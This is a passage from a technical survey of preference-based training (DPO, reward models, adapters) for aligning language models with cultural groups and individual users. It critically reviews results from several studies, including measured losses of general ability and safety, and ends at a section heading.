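Agarwal and colleagues also trained adapters on Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of preferences from about 3,500 annotators in five countries. They used only conversations whose prompts the annotators had written themselves, after being asked to discuss something that mattered to them or represented their values. This left 53,988 training rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, compared with 18,096 and 18,157 from PLURAL. The Community Alignment adapter did moderately better than the untrained model for India but not for Brazil.

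More rows don't necessarily contain more information about values. Annotators may choose a response because it is clearer or more helpful, whereas the responses in a PLURAL pair differ only in what they say someone should do. Some rows also come from "flattening" the data, which presumably turns one choice among several responses into several pairs. PLURAL also has two advantages in this test, because its prompts are dilemmas like GLOBE's and are all in English.

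In a separate comparison for India, the researchers controlled for the format by running the same two-stage procedure on invented personas from the PersonaHub collection instead of survey respondents.

| Training data for India | Pairs | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub | 5,000 | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, random sample | 5,000 | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all | 18,096 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

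With the same number of preference pairs, training on real survey answers reduced the error more than twice as much as training on a model's guesses about what a persona would want.

### How much of the movement is specific to a country?

The five adapters are much more alike than the five countries are. The average distance between two countries' GLOBE profiles is 0.494, while the average distance between two adapters is 0.089, or 18% as much. Some of that distance may be noise in the scoring.

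These figures imply that most of India's improvement was not specific to India. An adapter trained for another country can be no further from India's profile than the Indian adapter's own error plus the distance between the two adapters. If the Indian adapter is about as far from the others as a typical pair are from each other, that limit is 0.943 + 0.089, or 1.032. Even at that limit, the wrong country's adapter would have reduced the error for India by about 21%, three quarters of the reduction from the right one.

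A plausible explanation is that all five adapters moved toward what people in most countries value and away from the starting model's unusual profile. Results from two other starting models fit this. Agarwal and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters on Brazil, partly because Brazil is further from the global average than India, so a general shift would help less. The error fell by only 6.7% and 6.0%. But they had not tuned the training settings for Qwen, which could also explain the smaller gains.

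SFT on the preferred replies retained 23% of the variation between countries after one pass and 30% after two, more than DPO did. In the August study, by contrast, DPO separated opposing American groups better than SFT did. The two measures aren't equivalent, because the spread between adapters grows with any difference between them, including one in the wrong direction.

The human evaluation supports the overall shift but doesn't test whether it is specific to a country, because nobody compared, for example, the Indian adapter's answers with the Japanese adapter's. Participants saw two answers to a dilemma and chose the one more typical of values in their country. They chose the PLURAL adapter's answer over the untrained model's with an estimated probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Against the Community Alignment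 adapter, the figures were 62% in India and 52% in Brazil. The 36 dilemmas were those on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

Agarwal and colleagues tested general ability only in the Brazilian adapter, and only with MMLU and a short version of it. Its MMLU accuracy rose from 63.2% to 63.7%, and its score on the short version rose from 50.5% to 52.5%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a loss of more than about one point would probably have been visible. Agarwal and colleagues did not run an instruction-following benchmark on any adapter.

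Knowledge tests would also not detect any weakening of the model's safety training, which some of the preference pairs contradict. The pairs follow the survey even where a respondent justified bribery or said that men have more right to jobs than women. On average, the models barely moved toward their countries' views on gender egalitarianism, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that existing safety training may have limited the change.

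### Knowledge pairs rated by native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese about cultural facts, opinions, social norms, everyday common sense, and language and literature. Nine language models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10. The highest-rated answer became the chosen response and the lowest-rated the rejected response.

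The ratings mostly measure knowledge. Annotators were instructed to score any answer with wrong information below 6 and to reward correct answers for useful detail. An informed outsider could answer even some of the "opinion" questions, such as "What are the main ideas of Confucius?" The nine models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, so in most pairs the chosen answer probably came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The pairs therefore resemble the general-purpose ones that Lambert describes under "delta learning", except that the questions are about culture.

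Guo and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each language separately, updating all the weights with beta at 0.1. They used 1,513 training questions in Chinese, 757 in Japanese and 644 in Arabic. For comparison, they trained the same models on three general-purpose preference datasets: translated versions of UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and HelpSteer3, which has human ratings. GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to 150 new questions per culture against a human reference answer. Each cell below gives the score out of 10 before training, after DPO on the best general-purpose dataset for that cell, and after DPO on CARE.

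| Model | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 / 5.77 / 5.85 | 6.49 / 6.38 / 6.90 | 5.09 / 5.06 / 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 / 4.88 / 5.06 | 7.29 / 7.55 / 7.61 | 3.78 / 3.80 / 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 / 3.88 / 3.87 | 3.78 / 4.16 / 4.89 | 2.63 / 2.67 / 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 / 2.22 / 2.39 | 3.53 / 3.69 / 3.61 | 2.34 / 2.22 / 2.35 |

CARE beat the best general-purpose dataset in 10 of the 12 cells, but its average gain over the untrained models was only about 0.4 points. With 150 questions per cell, differences of less than 0.1 mean little. In Arabic, UltraFeedback alone produced about three quarters of CARE's average gain, so much of that gain probably came from learning to write better answers in Arabic. Guo and colleagues emphasise that the general datasets contained 3 to 17 times as many pairs as CARE, which is true in Arabic and for OpenOrca in Japanese.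 In Chinese, the general datasets were roughly the same size or smaller.

The choice of preference objective made little difference. Guo and colleagues also tried KTO and SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Averaged over the 12 cells, the scores were 4.57 for DPO, 4.62 for KTO and 4.44 for SimPO, compared with 4.19 before training. SFT on the human-written reference answers lowered the average to 3.69 and reduced Qwen's score in Chinese from 7.29 to 5.40, possibly because people wrote shorter answers than the models did and the judge gave higher scores to detailed answers.

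Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already have some knowledge of a culture and does little for those that don't. Mistral's small gains fit this, but Llama started almost as low in Chinese and gained more than a point, the largest improvement in the table. The Swallow models, versions of the same models with extra pre-training on Japanese text, provide better support. This pre-training raised Llama's score on the Japanese questions from 2.63 to 5.69, and DPO on CARE then added 0.32. The extra pre-training evidently gave the model far more knowledge of Japan than a few hundred preference pairs could.

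Guo and colleagues found little loss in the Llama versions' general scores. On MMLU in English, accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the original 69.1%. On exam questions in the training language, it changed by +0.1 points in Arabic, −0.3 in Chinese and +1.4 in Japanese. The Arabic and Chinese exams include questions about the region itself, so greater cultural knowledge could have raised those scores, but they barely changed. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 0.8 to 3.0 points, but training on the general-purpose pairs raised it by similar amounts. The study included no instruction-following benchmark.

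The same starting model scored 63.2% on MMLU in Agarwal and colleagues' tests and 69.1% here. This difference comes from the test set-up alone, and it is larger than any change either team measured after training.

### Choosing data that is both typical and distinctive

PLURAL's adapters are similar to one another, but better-chosen data might make models for different cultures more distinct. In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) generate questions and answers with a language model and keep those that are both representative of a culture and distinct from other cultures.

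To measure representativeness, the method has a language model play about 20 people who know the culture, including ordinary citizens and cultural experts. For an answer $y$ to question $x$, let $p_i(c\mid x,y)$ be the probability that simulated person $i$ assigns to the answer's coming from culture $c$. The score is the average increase in log-probability from seeing the answer:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[\log p_i(c\mid x,y)-\log p_i(c\mid x)\big]$$

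If every simulated person raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. An answer that could come from anywhere scores zero. To make answers distinctive, the method generates answers to the same question for other cultures and favours answers that differ from these in meaning. It then revises the questions to get more such answers, and repeats the process.

Yao and colleagues point out that the answers for other cultures could serve as rejected responses in DPO. However, they used SFT on the selected answers in all their experiments, so CAReDiO provides no direct evidence about DPO. Pairs built this way would also assume that people in one culture dislike answers typical of another, which was the weak point of Microsoft's pairs.

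The benchmarks separate knowledge from agreement with values. The table shows averages over up to 15 cultures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Test | What it measures | Untrained | Role-play prompt | CAReDiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, easy | Knowledge (%) | 72.0 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| CulturalBench, hard | Knowledge (%) | 38.9 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Match with survey answers (%) | 53.3 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
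| World Values Survey | Match with survey answers (%) | 59.7 | 65.0 | 65.3 |
| PRISM questions | Cultural fit of written answers (1 to 5) | 2.10 | 3.36 | 3.87 |

Training improved knowledge by only 1.3 to 1.5 points. It improved agreement with survey answers more, but prompting the model to act as a chatbot from the country did almost as well. Training had a clear advantage in written answers. Yao and colleagues told human annotators to give a 2 to a neutral answer that would suit any culture, so much of the rise in score from 2.10 reflects answers becoming visibly specific to a culture. Native speakers from four countries also preferred CAReDiO's answers to those of the other methods.

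Larger models gained less over the role-play prompt. For GPT-4.1, the overall average rose from 72.4 with the prompt to 73.4 with CAReDiO. Even that comparison needs caution, because the GlobalOpinionQA scores for CAReDiO and a rival dataset, CultureBank, are identical to two decimal places in seven of 14 countries. Separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely.

Selecting for distinctiveness seems to keep models of neighbouring cultures further apart. Yao and colleagues trained models for China, Japan and South Korea and tested each on survey answers from all three countries. The models matched their own country's answers 5.3 points more often than the other two countries' answers, compared with 2.4 points for models trained on CulturePark, an earlier synthetic dataset. The same test would be useful for Agarwal and colleagues' adapters.

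All the benchmarks in the results concern culture. Yao and colleagues used MMLU only as a stopping rule, ending training if the score fell by more than 10% of its original value. A model that started at 70% could therefore drop to 63% without triggering the rule.

Such a stopping rule guarantees little, as one of the comparison datasets shows. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, presumably with the same rule, on about 43,000 instructions from CultureInstruct, a dataset derived from web text. Llama's score fell from 68.8% to 46.2% on the easy version of CulturalBench and from 36.8% to 7.8% on the hard one, while its match with survey answers on GlobalOpinionQA rose by about two points. A model can therefore move toward a country's opinions while becoming much worse at answering questions about that country.

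### Reward models for seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used only preferences from real people. The pairs come from PRISM, and the chosen response in each pair is the one the participant scored higher. The researchers trained reward models, which score text but don't write it, for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

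Their method uses an existing "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, to find what is distinctive about a country. It first keeps the pairs on which the global model tends to disagree with the participant. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

$$W=\min\!\big(e^{(r_w-r_l)/T},\,1\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the global model's rewards for the participant's chosen and rejected responses and $T$ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls. With $T=1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the global model prefers the rejected response by 1, and 0.05 if it does so by 3. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement is likely to be a real difference in taste, while a strong one may be a careless rating or an extreme view. The drawback is that the method also mutes any strong disagreement that is truly cultural.

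The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each reward model matched the preferences of participants from its country, averaged over the seven countries. The OpenAssistant model is small, and the Tülu 3 model has 8 billion parameters.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All the country's pairs | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Disagreements only | 46.9 | 39.1 |
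| All pairs, weighted | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Disagreements, weighted | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Disagreements, weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The full method improved the OpenAssistant model by about one point over ordinary training on all the pairs and made Tülu 3 slightly worse. The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico alone. The test sets also draw on few people. Oh and colleagues reserved 15% of each country's participants for testing, so a country with 40 participants would have about six in its test set.

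Unweighted training on only the choices that the global model predicted wrongly for a country produced reward models that did worse than chance. The global model already predicted most of each country's choices correctly, because people everywhere share many preferences about chatbot answers. A reward model trained only on the exceptions learns to reverse the shared preferences too. DPO on pairs chosen only for their distinctiveness could have the same effect, although Oh and colleagues did not test this.

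On GlobalOpinionQA, the average similarity between the reward models' scores and real survey answers rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. The average covers only four countries, chosen because the method had done well on them in the PRISM tests. Similarity rose by about 9 points each for Chile, Mexico and Canada, and fell slightly for Australia. The three similar gains could come more from a general change in how the reward models spread their scores across the options than from anything learned about each country.

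Oh and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a chatbot, and neither PRISM nor GlobalOpinionQA tests general ability. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether a chatbot trained for one of these countries would still follow instructions as well as before.

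## One model for several groups

When there are too many groups or too few pairs for separate adapters, the simplest alternative is to pool every group's pairs and train a single model on all of them. Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A, 40% prefer response B, and the pooled data contains the pair once for each person. Let $m$ be the model's margin in favour of A. The average DPO loss and its slope are

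$$L(m)=-0.6\log\sigma(m)-0.4\log\sigma(-m)$$

$$L'(m)=\sigma(m)-0.6=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405$$

This margin matches neither group in the earlier example, whose 90:10 and 30:70 splits correspond to margins of 2.2 and −0.85.

Even a small margin, such as 0.405 in favour of A, implies a large change in what the model writes. With beta at 0.1, it requires a gap of 4.05 between the two log-ratios, which multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58. A starting model that was equally likely to write either response would end up choosing A 98% of the time. For the 70:30 split in the PLURAL example, the margin of 0.85 corresponds to a factor of nearly 5,000, so a small margin doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will still reflect the minority's view. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it moves the model toward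 it.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) saw this in *No Preference Left Behind* when they trained two small models on conflicting opinions. During training, the margin rose on test pairs that favoured the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling on pairs that favoured the least common one.

Naming the group in the prompt lets the model learn each group's own margin, which in the example lowers the average loss from 0.673 to 0.468. The methods below extend this idea or address other problems with pooled data. None of the papers that introduced them tested the models on IFEval, IFBench, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard, so any evidence about general instruction-following is indirect.

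### A description of the reader in the prompt

Many preference datasets don't record which group a person belonged to. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to guess what kind of person would prefer each response. They gave it a prompt with two responses and asked for a one-sentence persona of someone who would prefer the chosen response, then for a persona of someone who would prefer the rejected one. In an example about taking brownies to a cake sale, a person who values simplicity might like the direct answer that most people chose, while a practical person might prefer the rejected answer because it also covers packaging.

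GPT-4o correctly predicted which response a persona was meant to prefer in 91% of cases. Three PhD students judged a sample of the personas for rejected responses to be plausible, but thought they described slightly fewer people than the personas for chosen responses.

Balepur and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: advice questions, general dialogues, and memory aids for vocabulary. They used SFT followed by DPO, with LoRA. The DPO stage used a beta of 0.1 and only 132 to 982 pairs per dataset. Each prompt included the persona written for the chosen response.

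The main models did not train on the personas for rejected responses. Someone who prefers the rejected response to the chosen one might like a third response better than either, so reversing the labels for those personas may not teach a model to serve both kinds of reader well. When Balepur and colleagues included both personas in training on the dialogues, the answers became more personalised but worse overall. A judge preferred their quality to that of an ordinary DPO model's answers in 12.2% of cases, down from 25.4% with chosen-response personas alone.

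The main models were therefore never trained on the same pair with opposite labels. They could still learn to use the personas, because each persona contained a hint about how the two responses differed. Llama had written it after being shown which one was preferred.

To measure the benefit, Balepur and colleagues gave the same personas to ordinary DPO models and had Prometheus, an open judge model, compare their answers with those of the persona-trained models on personalisation and quality. They combined the two win rates, ignoring ties, into a score that is 0 for evenly matched models and 100 if the persona-trained model wins every time. They report an average of 13.4 for common personas (those written for chosen responses) and 23.7 for uncommon ones (those written for rejected responses). The table shows the scores for each dataset, averaged over two ways of selecting test personas where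 both are available.

| Dataset | Common personas | Uncommon personas |
|---|---|---|
| Advice questions | +16.9 | +19.6 |
| Dialogues | +6.4 | +32.1 |
| Dialogues, excluding repetitive answers | −11.2 | +17.3 |
| Memory aids | +20.7 | +13.3 |

The larger benefit for uncommon personas comes almost entirely from the dialogue dataset. Models trained on it sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Without those repetitive answers, persona training helped people with uncommon tastes but gave people with common tastes worse answers than ordinary DPO did. This is plausible because ordinary DPO already learns the majority's taste.

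A small human study supports the method for advice questions. Eight students wrote 144 personas of their own and rated the answers. They found the persona-trained model's advice clearly better tailored and just as good at answering the question, but the improvement on the dialogues was minor.

The judge's quality rating is the closest thing to a test of general ability. On the dialogues, the persona-trained model with a persona lost on quality to the ordinary DPO model without one, by 49.4% to 25.4%. But the judge rated quality without the persona, so it could have given lower ratings to answers tailored to one reader. When both models received the persona, the persona-trained one won slightly more often on quality across the three datasets, by 39.3% to 31.5%. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from tailoring the answer, and persona prompts can reduce instruction-following even without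 training.

People who don't describe themselves could be worse off. Balepur and colleagues gave everyone the same general-purpose persona, such as a "solution-focused" user for the dialogues. The persona-trained model lost to ordinary DPO on quality by 43.5% to 19.6% on the dialogues and by 37.2% to 23.8% on memory aids, and tied on advice questions. They suggest sending such requests to a model trained without personas as one remedy.

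Unlike training one adapter per group, this method needs no group labels and can respond to descriptions that never appeared in training. However, a much larger model has to write the personas, and every user has to provide a description. The trained model also tends to follow whatever the description contains. Balepur and colleagues found that irrelevant or malicious personas could produce inaccurate or biased answers.

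### Extra weight for the worst-served group

Even when the prompt names the group, a model may neglect a small group whose pairs contribute little to the average loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the worst group's loss instead of the average. If $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$'s pairs, with the group's name or description in each prompt, the objective is

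$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{\alpha}\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. The two forms are equal because the maximum on the right puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

The algorithm updates the weights and the model in turn. Each step draws a pair at random from all $N$ pairs, of which $N_g$ belong to that pair's group, and computes its loss $\ell=-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$. The updates are

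$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\Big(\eta_\alpha\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\frac{N}{N_g}\,\alpha_g\nabla_\theta\,\ell$$

with all the weights rescaled to sum to one in between. The step sizes $\eta_\alpha$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. Groups with high losses gain weight, which makes the model take larger steps on their pairs. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for the fact that small groups come up less often. (The paper's description of the algorithm omits the minus sign in $\ell$, which would favour the best-served groups instead.)

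The prompt must name the group. Without the name, the model has only one margin for the two groups in the earlier example, and their losses are equal only when that margin is zero. Minimising the worse loss would therefore hold the margin at zero, and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

If the prompt names the group, a large enough model with enough data could reach every group's optimum under ordinary DPO too. The weights matter only when the groups compete for limited data, training time or model capacity. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

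The method can also give a group more weight because its members disagree with each other, even when the model already fits that group as well as it can. In the example, the lowest possible loss is 0.325 for the group that splits 90:10 and 0.611 for the one that splits 30:70. If the model had already reached both optima and the groups started with equal weights, then with $\eta_\alpha$ at 0.1 the more divided group would hold about 95% of the weight after about 50 draws from each group, although no further training could reduce its loss. To limit the harm to other groups, Ramesh and colleagues also propose minimising a mixture of the average loss and the highest group loss, but they leave open how to choose the balance.

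They tested the DPO version only on a small synthetic problem, where it gave the worst-off group a lower loss than ordinary DPO did. For their language-model experiment, they used a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let $h$ be the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. IPO replaces the DPO loss with $(h-1/(2\beta))^2$, which gives the gap a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5. On the pooled 60:40 pair, IPO would settle at a gap of 1, compared with 4.05 for DPO.

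The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with 309 to 712 examples for each of Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Over five runs, the weighted version improved the loss and accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. These gains are in ranking survey options, and the experiment did not test whether the model could still hold a conversation.

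The advantage over separate adapters is that groups can share what they have in common while the smallest ones keep some influence. The drawbacks are that this approach needs group labels, adds another setting to tune, and may give worse results on average.

Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation for group relative policy optimisation, the online method that Ali and colleagues compared with DPO. The "group" in the online method is a set of answers to one prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies the online method to treat people with different preferences more equally.

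### Predicting the spread of opinion first

A model can satisfy every group's majority and still ignore disagreement within the groups, as the adapters trained on each American group's most common survey answer did. Yao, Cai and colleagues designed Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) to reproduce that disagreement. The model first writes a belief $b$, such as "somewhat good job", and then a response that expresses it. The probability of a response is therefore a sum over the possible beliefs:

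$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_b p_\theta(b\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid b,x)$$

The training loss has one part for the belief and one for the response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b\mid x),\,p^*(b\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(b\mid x)}_{\text{belief}}+\underbrace{\ell_{\text{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l\mid x,b)}_{\text{response}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the share of the group that holds each belief. For example, when asked about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% answered "somewhat good job" and 8% "very bad job". The response part is the ordinary DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt. Two people who disagree no longer give contradictory labels, because their pairs come with different beliefs. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that the method reduces to ordinary DPO when there is only one possible belief.

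For their main experiment, Yao, Cai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 turn questions from GlobalOpinionQA into short dialogues, with a reply for each answer option. They trained separate models for the US, Pakistan and South Africa. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the beliefs predicted by the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the real ones. A distance of 0 is a perfect match.

| Country | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
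|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO more than doubled the SFT model's distance from the real opinions, as the calculation for pooled pairs would predict. GDPO reduced the distance by a third to a half, mostly by training the model directly on the real percentages. The response part of the loss did not make the spread of beliefs accurate when used alone.

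The distances also measure only the belief that the model writes first. According to GPT-4o, the response that followed expressed that belief in only 57% to 59% of cases. This is higher than the 44% to 47% for SFT, but the spread of opinions in the responses could still be far from the real one. In a second experiment, where the model predicted a film's star rating and then wrote a review, GDPO again matched the real spread of ratings best.

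Yao, Cai and colleagues train a separate GDPO model for each group and leave combining groups to later work. Adding the group's name to the prompt might be enough to let one model serve several groups, since it could then predict a different spread of beliefs for each. GDPO added 16% to training time for GPT-2 Large, the smaller of the two models they tested. A greater practical obstacle is that each training pair needs a belief label, which most preference datasets lack. GPT-2 Large and Pythia had no general instruction training before these experiments, so the results don't show whether GDPO would damage a chatbot that already follows instructions.

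### Letting the strength of preferences vary

Pooled data mixes choices that people felt strongly about with choices that they barely cared about. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, represent this difference by letting beta vary. In the DPO loss, beta also determines how closely people's choices follow the gap $h$ between the log-ratios. When it is small, choices are close to random even if the gap is large. MixDPO replaces the fixed value with a probability distribution and learns its shape during training, using the loss

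$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

Suppose beta is 0.02 for half of all choices and 0.18 for the other half, an average of 0.1. When $h$ is zero, a pair's gradient is as large as in ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1. When $h$ is −30, the model strongly contradicts the label, and the gradient is about a sixth of what ordinary DPO would give, because the label likely came from a nearly random choice.

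This protects the model from careless labels, but it could suppress the preferences of a minority that consistently disagrees with everyone else. It also doesn't resolve the conflict in the 60:40 example, where the best model still predicts that 60% of people prefer A. Imai and colleagues state that they model differences in how strongly people prefer something, not in which option they prefer.

They tested two shapes for the distribution, log-normal and gamma, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with those of its SFT version on 425 held-out prompts per dataset. The table shows Pythia's win rates on PRISM and on Anthropic's HH dataset of helpful and harmless responses. The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for the same settings.

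| Dataset and source | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, main text | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, appendix | 58.7% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic HH, main text | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, appendix | 69.6% | 65.3% | 58.1% |

MixDPO's headline gain of 11.2 points on PRISM shrinks to 5.3 in the appendix. On Anthropic HH, the gamma version lost about 11 points for Pythia and 17 for Llama in the main results. The log-normal version had a small gain for Pythia in the main results but a loss in the appendix. MixDPO may help on data where people disagree a lot, but these figures are too inconsistent to show how much.

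Imai and colleagues also report that MixDPO served demographic subgroups in PRISM better. They measured this by the average difference in log-probability between the preferred and dispreferred responses. That average can rise just because the model becomes more certain about pairs it already ordered correctly, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that the model satisfied more of each subgroup's preferences.

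MixDPO needs no group labels and adds only 2% to training time with the log-normal distribution and 10% with the gamma distribution. But it produces one model for everyone and can't identify a user's group, so it can't replace separate adapters where groups want opposite things. The win rates are a rough check on answer quality, but the prompts came from the same datasets as the training pairs.

### Predicting preferences from a few examples

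An earlier method shared information between groups without changing the language model. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a separate, smaller network to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. They trained it on many groups, giving it some of each group's survey answers and having it predict the rest. It could then make predictions for a new group without further training.

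Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, using Alpaca 7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to represent the text. Given 15 or 20 example questions from each new group, the method predicted the group's actual distribution of answers more closely than any alternative tested did, including SFT for each group. The average improvement over the next-best method was 7.1% for the American groups and 8.4% for the countries.

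This approach suits groups with far too few pairs to train their own adapter, but the network only scores responses. To change what a chatbot writes, a developer would have to use those scores to choose between its answers or to train it. The experiments stopped at predicting survey answers, so they could not have harmed the language model's own abilities. Zhao and colleagues warned that aligning a chatbot with a group's preferences could make it less helpful or more harmful, and left measuring the effect to later researchers.

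## Experiments that measured a loss of general ability

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much general ability models lose when they are trained for individual users, a loss called the "personalization tax". The loss was large on some data, whereas Mondal and colleagues' group-trained models had shown no clear loss. However, Dong and colleagues trained reward models rather than chatbots.

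### Reward models for individual users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. TL;DR contains Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and five human annotators' choices between them. The other two are synthetic. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users. In P-SOUPS, users are defined by combinations of opposing preferences about expertise, amount of information and style, so they disagree about almost every pair of responses.

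The table shows how often each method predicted a user's choices correctly after training on the largest amount of data. Most of the methods build on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Method | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| One model for everyone's pooled choices | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| One model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
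| Separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RM (a learned code for each user) | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning (a code inferred from the user's choices) | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| Zhao and colleagues' predictor | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| Three of the user's similar past choices in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |

Separate models did well on both synthetic datasets. Personalized RM did better still, because it also learns what the users have in common. The model that received only an ID did no better than the pooled model. Unlike a description such as "novice programmer", an arbitrary ID doesn't indicate what a user wants. This result is therefore only weak evidence against naming the group in the prompt.

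Personalisation helped unusual users most. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted that user's choices correctly 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Personalized RM was correct 57% of the time, and the user's own model was correct 71% of the time.

Dong and colleagues measured the loss of general ability with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better response higher. They started with an existing reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, and trained it further on each dataset. They published scores from before and after this training for three of the methods.

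| Data | Training | Users' choices | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 51–65% | 96% | 60% | 84% | 92% |
| TL;DR | Pooled | 63% | 95% | 58% | 83% | 87% |
| TL;DR | User ID | 66% | 97% | 61% | 83% | 93% |
| TL;DR | Separate | 65% | 97% | 62% | 84% | 93% |
| Personal-LLM | Pooled | 73% | 91% | 47% | 75% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM | User ID | 72% | 91% | 47% | 75% | 83% |
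| Personal-LLM | Separate | 77% | 94% | 55% | 83% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 49% | 65% | 49% | 58% | 70% |
| P-SOUPS | User ID | 50% | 74% | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate | 66% | 76% | 58% | 77% | 82% |

On P-SOUPS, the separate models lost 20 points on ordinary chat, 10 on safety and 7 on reasoning. On Personal-LLM they lost at most 5 points, and on TL;DR they lost no points.

According to the paper's abstract, personalisation can reduce safety by up to 20%. Safety losses that large occurred only in the pooled model and the user-ID model on P-SOUPS, and neither had learned to predict any user's choices. The pooled model also scored below the separate models in every RewardBench category on all three datasets, although it was not personalised. The losses therefore seem to come from training on these pairs rather than from personalisation, and giving each user a separate model reduced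 them.

Dong and colleagues attribute the stable scores on TL;DR to its users disagreeing less. At least one user dissented on 49% of its pairs, compared with 87% for Personal-LLM and 100% for P-SOUPS. But at least 30% of users dissented on 27% of TL;DR's pairs, compared with only 16% of Personal-LLM's. A simpler explanation is that training barely changed the TL;DR models, so they had little chance of getting worse. Their accuracy on users' choices stayed within two points of the starting model's 65%.

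These results apply only partly to DPO. Reward models and DPO models minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss, so training pairs that distort a reward model's scores on unrelated prompts could also distort a DPO model's log-ratios. One could check this by using those log-ratios to rank the responses in each RewardBench pair.

A DPO model's output also depends on its reference model. Suppose training slightly raises the log-ratio of an unsafe answer above that of a safe one. The log-ratios now rank the pair wrongly, but if the reference model almost never gave the unsafe answer, the trained model will still almost never give it. A 20-point drop on RewardBench therefore doesn't imply an equal drop in the quality of a chatbot's answers.

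### DPO pairs that teach a model to ignore the user's details

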